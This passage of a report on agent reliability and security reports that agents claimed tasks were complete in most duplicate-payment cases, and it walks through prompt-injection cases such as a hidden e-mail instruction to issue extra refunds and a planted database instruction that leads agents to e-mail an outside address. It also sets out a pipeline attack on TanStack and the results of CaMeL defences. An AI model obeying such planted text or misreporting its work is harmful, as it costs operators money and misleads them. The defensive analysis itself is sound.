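3. They repeat the tests, including those with false data and hostile text. Counting correct answers is not enough, because models with similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they fabricate, as Kaynar and colleagues found.
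4. Managers review the permissions. The new provider will receive customers' e-mails and orders, so the retailer needs a suitable contract. It may also want a person to approve payments until the new model has a record of handling them safely.

The first job may take an afternoon, while the others could take weeks. A gateway helps mainly with the first. OpenAI warns Cursor's users that a gateway may not pass on every setting a model supports, so even that job may need some checking.

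Switching to an older model from the same company should usually be easier. A retailer that had moved its agent to Fable 5 on June 10 could have returned to its previous Claude model if it had kept the old configuration. It already had working prompts and test results for that model.

### When to wait and when to switch

| Event | Warning | Duration | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | None | About 14.5 hours | Copies in another region |
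| Cloudflare outage | None | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in full | A route that avoids Cloudflare |
| Fable 5 suspension | None | 19 days | Another Claude model or a competitor's |
| Cursor cutoff | 76 days | Never took effect | Claude or Grok in Cursor, or a customer's own key for some features |
| GPT-5 retirement | 6 months | Permanent | A newer OpenAI model or a competitor's |

The Fable 5 suspension came without warning, like an outage, but lasted long enough to make switching to another model worthwhile. A retailer that needed three days to move its agent would have avoided 16 days of downtime by starting when Fable 5 disappeared, whereas starting the same work during the AWS outage would not have helped.

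The retailer would not have known this on June 12, when nobody outside the government could say how long the restrictions would last. It could reasonably have started testing a substitute at once and stopped if the original model returned. This would have used some engineering time if the interruption was short, but avoided losing several more days if it was long.

Notice gives an operator time to test, but it can also lead to work that proves unnecessary. A company that moved its developers off OpenAI's models in October would have finished before the cutoff, then learned in December that they could have stayed. The work may still have been worth doing, because OpenAI had shown it was willing to end the arrangement and the tested substitute would also be useful in an outage.

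## Protective measures and how well they have been tested

A tested substitute model helps when a provider withdraws the original, but it won't stop a malicious package or a double payment, so operators need several kinds of protection. Researchers have tested some of these in thousands of simulated tasks. The evidence for others comes mainly from engineering experience and past attacks.

### Pinning keeps out repairs as well as attacks

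Pinning keeps later malicious releases away from the agent. It keeps out later repairs too, until someone updates the pin.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured both effects on npm. The study simulated which packages real projects would have installed on several dates over 12 months. One version of each project had every direct dependency pinned.

| Average per project | Control | Direct dependencies pinned |
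|---|---|---|
| Packages free to update automatically | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Outdated packages | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Vulnerable packages | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Pinning a package does not pin its dependencies, which is why the first row hardly changes. In projects with more than 498 dependencies, pinning increased the number of packages free to update. When two packages need different versions of a third, npm installs both versions, and each can add further dependencies.

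The title is too pessimistic for anyone running a finished application. The retailer in the refund example can use a lockfile, which pins transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. But package authors cannot pass a lockfile on to the people who install their packages, and new versions can enter whenever someone regenerates the file. The simulation also assumed that developers never updated their pins by hand, so a team that reviews updates every month would have fewer outdated packages than the simulation predicts.

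A few important maintainers could protect many others by pinning their dependencies. In a second simulation, the maintainers of 100 selected packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed each update. This reduced the average spread of a malicious release by nearly 30%, or by up to 75% if npm let packages pass on their full list of pinned versions. The result fits the prediction that a few shared components matter most. However, the simulation assumed that reviewers caught every malicious update immediately, which real reviewers would not.

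None of this helps with code that runs on a vendor's server, because the retailer has no file to pin. The retailer can only check how the tool behaves, for instance by making repeated test calls.

### Waiting a few days before installing

A cooldown is a rule against installing a release until it has been public for a set time. It relies on someone else discovering an attack first. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, in eight of which the attackers had a window of less than a week. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them. It would also have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within hours.

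Both samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered, so the success rate against all attacks is probably lower. A cooldown can still work even if every customer waits, because security companies scan new packages without installing them in a live system.

A cooldown on new releases also delays fixes. An operator can make an exception for urgent security fixes, but an attacker might then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The protection also depends on the exact setting. The package manager pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but it still installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

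*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating packages, adopted a cooldown in the ten months after GitHub introduced the feature. They usually chose seven days. One further project wrote the setting incorrectly, so its cooldown delayed nothing. GitHub has since made three days the default (Willison, 2026). The study did not measure how many attacks the cooldowns prevented.

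### What a signature proves

Many projects now sign releases without a long-lived key that an attacker could steal. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the release pipeline proves its identity to a certificate service and receives a short-lived certificate. It signs the file with that certificate, and a public log records the signature. The pipeline can also sign a provenance statement that identifies the source code and pipeline used to produce the file.

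Provenance is most useful against what *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls a publishing compromise, in which an attacker uses stolen credentials to upload a malicious file. That file may lack the provenance statement that the real pipeline would have produced. Provenance is less useful against a build compromise, in which the attacker gets malicious code into the pipeline itself. LiteLLM suffered a publishing compromise in March and a build compromise in October.

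A missing statement of origin can warn only users who check for it. An optional pnpm setting checks automatically, refusing any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found two weaknesses in this setting. In a count of npm malware reports, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with. The setting did flag 17 reconstructed malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by using access they already had to add the missing evidence.

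The setting also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 blocks. Software can't determine from this evidence alone whether a maintainer or an attacker skipped the usual pipeline.

An attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, shows what happens when the pipeline itself is compromised. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the attack, which took place on May 11, 2026:

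1. The attacker proposed a code change. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the permissions of TanStack's own repository.
2. The code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that the release pipeline later reused.
3. When the release pipeline ran, the planted code copied its short-lived identity token from the computer's memory. The attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

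All of these files had valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository and pipeline. A customer who checked for both would have accepted them.

SLSA is a security standard that grades build systems by level. npm's provenance is at Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the provenance statement. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache or reach the signing secrets. The organisation behind SLSA says a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. That follows from the requirements, but it is the organisation's argument about its own standard, not a test result.

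Other checks might have caught the attack without better provenance. Both pipeline runs that published malicious files ended with a "failed" status, so an alert for publications from failed runs would have exposed them within minutes. An independent group could also have built the packages from the same source on its own computers and compared the results. *Kettle* (2026) proposes running builds inside a hardware enclave, the kind of protected area that AEGIS uses for routers, so that the machine's owner cannot alter a build unnoticed. But an enclave will still build and certify malicious source code.

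### Credentials that can do less

Limits on credentials and tools are meant to reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. An expiry date helps when an attacker finds an old credential. LiteLLM's leaked master key was 136 days old when the attacker used it, so with a 90-day limit it would already have stopped working. TanStack's token was short-lived, but the attacker's code was running alongside it and used it while it was still valid. Preventing that would have required keeping the token where the code couldn't reach it.

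A credential can also be narrow, permitting only a few actions. For example, the payment company could give the refund agent a credential that can return money only to the card used for an order, up to the amount the customer paid.

- A hidden instruction to send twenty other refunds to one customer's card would fail, because each refund can go only to its own customer's card.
- A router that changed the recipient would fail for the same reason.
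- The stale exchange rate that produced a refund of 104.69 US dollars would also fail if the customer had originally paid 100.

A limit on what an agent can do with payments works partly because the payment company enforces it. If the rule were only in the agent's instructions, a prompt injection might override it. Even with the limit, the agent could still refund someone who didn't deserve it.

Isolation means running a component where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025) recommends it for third-party plugins. If the retailer's gateway had been able to contact only its model providers, the malware in LiteLLM could not have sent stolen keys to an unfamiliar address. Isolation is less effective against a tool that misuses access it needs. The malicious server postmark-mcp sent hidden copies of users' messages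 as ordinary e-mails, so a sandbox that allowed e-mail would have let them through.

In the study of ClawHub skills, replacing a general shell with a narrower tool cut successful attacks from 92 out of 97 to 10. This is the best direct test of a narrower tool. The LiteLLM and TanStack attacks show which limits would have mattered in those cases, but not how much an average operator would gain from them. Measuring that would require comparing similar systems with broad and narrow credentials.

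### A refund under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what an agent can do after it reads hostile text. It uses one language model to plan and another to read untrusted material, with an ordinary program between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Applied to the customer with the broken lamp, it would work like this:

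1. The retailer's program asks the planning model to handle the newest refund request. The planning model sees this request and the tool descriptions, but not the e-mail.
2. The planning model writes a short computer program. It reads the e-mail, extracts an order number, looks up the order, converts the price and pays the card on the order.
3. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the e-mail. It passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the order number.
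4. The interpreter labels the number as untrusted and keeps track of every value that depends on it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the retailer's rules. One rule might be that the order must belong to the person who sent the e-mail.

The e-mail might contain a hidden instruction to refund twenty other orders. The planning model never reads it, and the finished program contains only one payment. The quarantined model might follow the instruction and return the wrong order number, but it cannot add a step. If it returns the wrong number, the rule in step 5 has to catch the error.

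CaMeL does not check whether data is true. A false exchange rate would pass through the program and change the payment. Untrusted data can also determine which planned steps the program takes. If the plan grants a refund whenever a customer reports damage, a customer can get one by lying. Because CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted input to the planning model, a poisoned description could corrupt the plan.

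### Security and task completion with CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent coordinates several others. They ran 949 attack cases against each model in each arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
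| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinator agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. Another agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, and the records contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator included that instruction in the summary it sent to a notification agent. Although every agent had CaMeL, the notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as trusted and added a step to e-mail an outside address.

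Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's result, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. These attacks succeeded in none of 949 cases, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

The protection makes agents less capable. On 112 ordinary professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. One difficulty is that the planning model must write its program before it sees any results, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance.

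On the benchmark, CaMeL therefore left GPT-5.5 with substantially more unfinished tasks and no measurable gain in security. It could still be useful for strong models. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods in a larger test succeeded against every leading model. An operator whose agent moves money may accept more unfinished tasks in exchange for a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement. An operator whose agent only summarises public web pages probably should not accept that trade-off.

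CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It turns the planning model's program into a map of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. One of its rules is:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path", and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment in which untrusted text determines the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks the rule, the planning model receives the path that broke it and tries again before any tool runs, so no actions need to be undone.

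Applied strictly, this rule could block every refund in the example, because the order number comes from the customer's e-mail and the amount depends on the order number. The retailer would have to decide when a value from its order database counts as trusted, and a mistake there could reintroduce the vulnerability. The checker also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

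### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

Operators also need to keep agents working through ordinary faults. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, includes several standard remedies. A timeout stops the agent from waiting forever. EffGen retries a call only after a temporary fault or when a service is receiving too many requests. A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures, waits, then sends a trial call. If the trial call succeeds, the circuit breaker allows normal calls again.

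Retries need limits because many agents may be calling the same failing service. The test program in *ContinuityBench* (2026) roughly doubles the wait after each failure, up to 30 seconds, and makes at most five attempts. It also adds a random fraction of a second to the wait so that clients don't all retry at once. Limits like these address the kind of overload that slowed the recoveries at AWS and Cloudflare.

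How an agent responds to a failed call also depends on the program that runs it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compared three such programs. With one, the agent called a different tool after 68% of failures, while with another it finished the run without any further tool calls after 49% of failures. Operators who rely on the program's default may get a finished answer when they wanted a retry.

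An agent can keep working through a short outage by using a cached value, if that value has an expiry time. The retailer might accept a stored exchange rate for ten minutes and then pause refunds. The ten minutes should start when the bank set the rate, not when the agent fetched it. Otherwise, if a feed keeps returning last month's rate, the agent will treat it as current at every request.

A second supplier helps during longer interruptions if it doesn't share the fault. ContinuityBench tests a switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic model mid-conversation. The program forwards the full history, and in one example the second model correctly recalls a project's codename. Recalling a codename is much easier than applying a refund policy the way the first model did, so this result doesn't replace the retailer's own tests.

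### When a retry pays twice

Retrying a payment after a timeout can pay the customer twice, and checking first doesn't always prevent this. In the refund example, the first request might still be on its way:

1. The agent requests a payment of 100 US dollars, but the request gets stuck in the payment company's system.
2. The call times out. The agent checks the list of payments and finds nothing.
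3. The agent requests the payment again, and it succeeds.
4. A minute later, the payment company processes the first request too. The customer has received 200 dollars.

Even a careful agent cannot tell at step 2 whether a request is delayed or lost. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. Without that limit, an agent that always retries lost requests must sometimes also retry delayed ones.

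A unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key, lets the retailer retry a request without knowing whether the first one went through. The retailer attaches a key such as "refund-4812" to the first request and to every retry. The payment company carries out only one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. If the first request is delayed and arrives after the retry, it has no effect.

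Li tested nine models on simulated services that charge cards, send e-mail, publish posts and deploy software. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the request was delayed, they duplicated an action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, actions were duplicated in 74% of cases, because no error appeared and the models had nothing to check.

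In a test with four models, offering keys for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates from delayed requests occurred because the agent had sent its first attempt without a key. When agents reused the original key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate.

Li also tested waiting before the check, with delays of either 90 seconds or anything from 40 seconds to two hours.

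| Method | No duplicate, 90-second delay | No duplicate, varied delay | Average time, varied delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys, attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The percentages show the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly with no duplicate. Waiting works very well if the payment company guarantees a short maximum delay. Without that guarantee, keys are safer and faster.

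Automatic retries can make matters worse. When a program silently repeated an agent's failed requests, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agents reported that the task was complete, so the retailer should compare its payments with its orders rather than rely on the agent's report.

The retailer's program should also choose the key, rather than leaving the choice to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the irrelevant one was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

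A key created by a program can still fail to prevent a duplicate payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the exchange rate changed between two attempts at a refund, the amount and therefore the key would change, and the customer could be paid twice. The key would also change if the retry fell in the next block of time. Using a fixed number for each refund as the key, and storing it with the original amount, avoids both problems.

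*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key through its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version. In a mathematical model, repeating a request without a key could repeat both the order and the payment. The paper identified this as a flaw in the specification and did not report any customers losing money.

If a service accepts no keys and offers no way to check, the agent can ask a person. In Li's tests, the strongest models did so in 87% of the relevant cases. They produced fewer duplicates with these services (13%) than with services that let them check (at least 28%), because a check can give false confidence. The simulated person always knew the true outcome and answered after 15 minutes, whereas a real employee might have to phone the payment company and wait until morning.

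### What guidance and law require

OWASP, which publishes free security guidance, recommends that operators of MCP systems verify signatures, keep a bill of materials, pin versions, install from an internal copy of approved packages, scan dependencies and isolate plugins. The checklist includes no test results, and some of the measures protect less than they appear to. For example, verifying signatures would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM.

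MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes how attackers use poisoned tools to reach an agent's other tools. MITRE has not yet linked any defences from its companion catalogue to the entry, so operators can use it to name the threat consistently but not to choose a defence.

US government guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies. The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that software makers protect their build systems, record where components came from and give customers a way to verify releases. The National Security Agency's 2026 guidance on MCP also warns about repeated calls.

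The Digital Operational Resilience Act, one of two European laws that create binding duties, has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their continuity plans, report major incidents and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. The law doesn't cover the retailer, but it may cover the retailer's payment company. Even with an exit plan, a bank may struggle to leave a supplier, because most of the critical functions that banks outsource are hard to substitute.

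The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the European Union. It requires manufacturers to choose outside components carefully, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM). Since September 2026, they have also had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties begin in December 2027.

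The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, but skills get most of their packages through other skills. The law generally leaves out stand-alone online services, so it may not cover a remote data feed. It also exempts open-source software published outside any commercial activity. That exemption is close to Depierre's view that volunteers are not suppliers, and it leaves companies responsible for checking the volunteer code they use.

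### Measures for each kind of failure

| Failure | Main measures | Evidence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Timeouts, limited retries, request keys, a second supplier | Keys cut duplicate actions from 28% to 4% in Li's simulation | Faults that both suppliers share; duplicates at services without keys |
| Wrong | A separate source, expiry times, payment limits | Monitors reduced fabrication after incomplete data only from 38.3% to 32.1% | Small errors; old data with no date or a false one |
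| Changed | Lockfiles, reviewed updates, behaviour probes | Probes cut wrong values from 93 to 20 in one experiment | Changes on remote servers that the test calls miss |
| Hostile | Cooldowns, provenance checks, narrow credentials, isolation, CaMeL | A one-day wait kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction; CaMeL cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2% in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues | Attacks that stay hidden during the wait; hijacked pipelines; false data; poisoned tool descriptions |
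| Withdrawn | Stored copies, a tested substitute, an exit plan | Mainly incidents, such as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 | Services with no equivalent; substitutes that behave differently |
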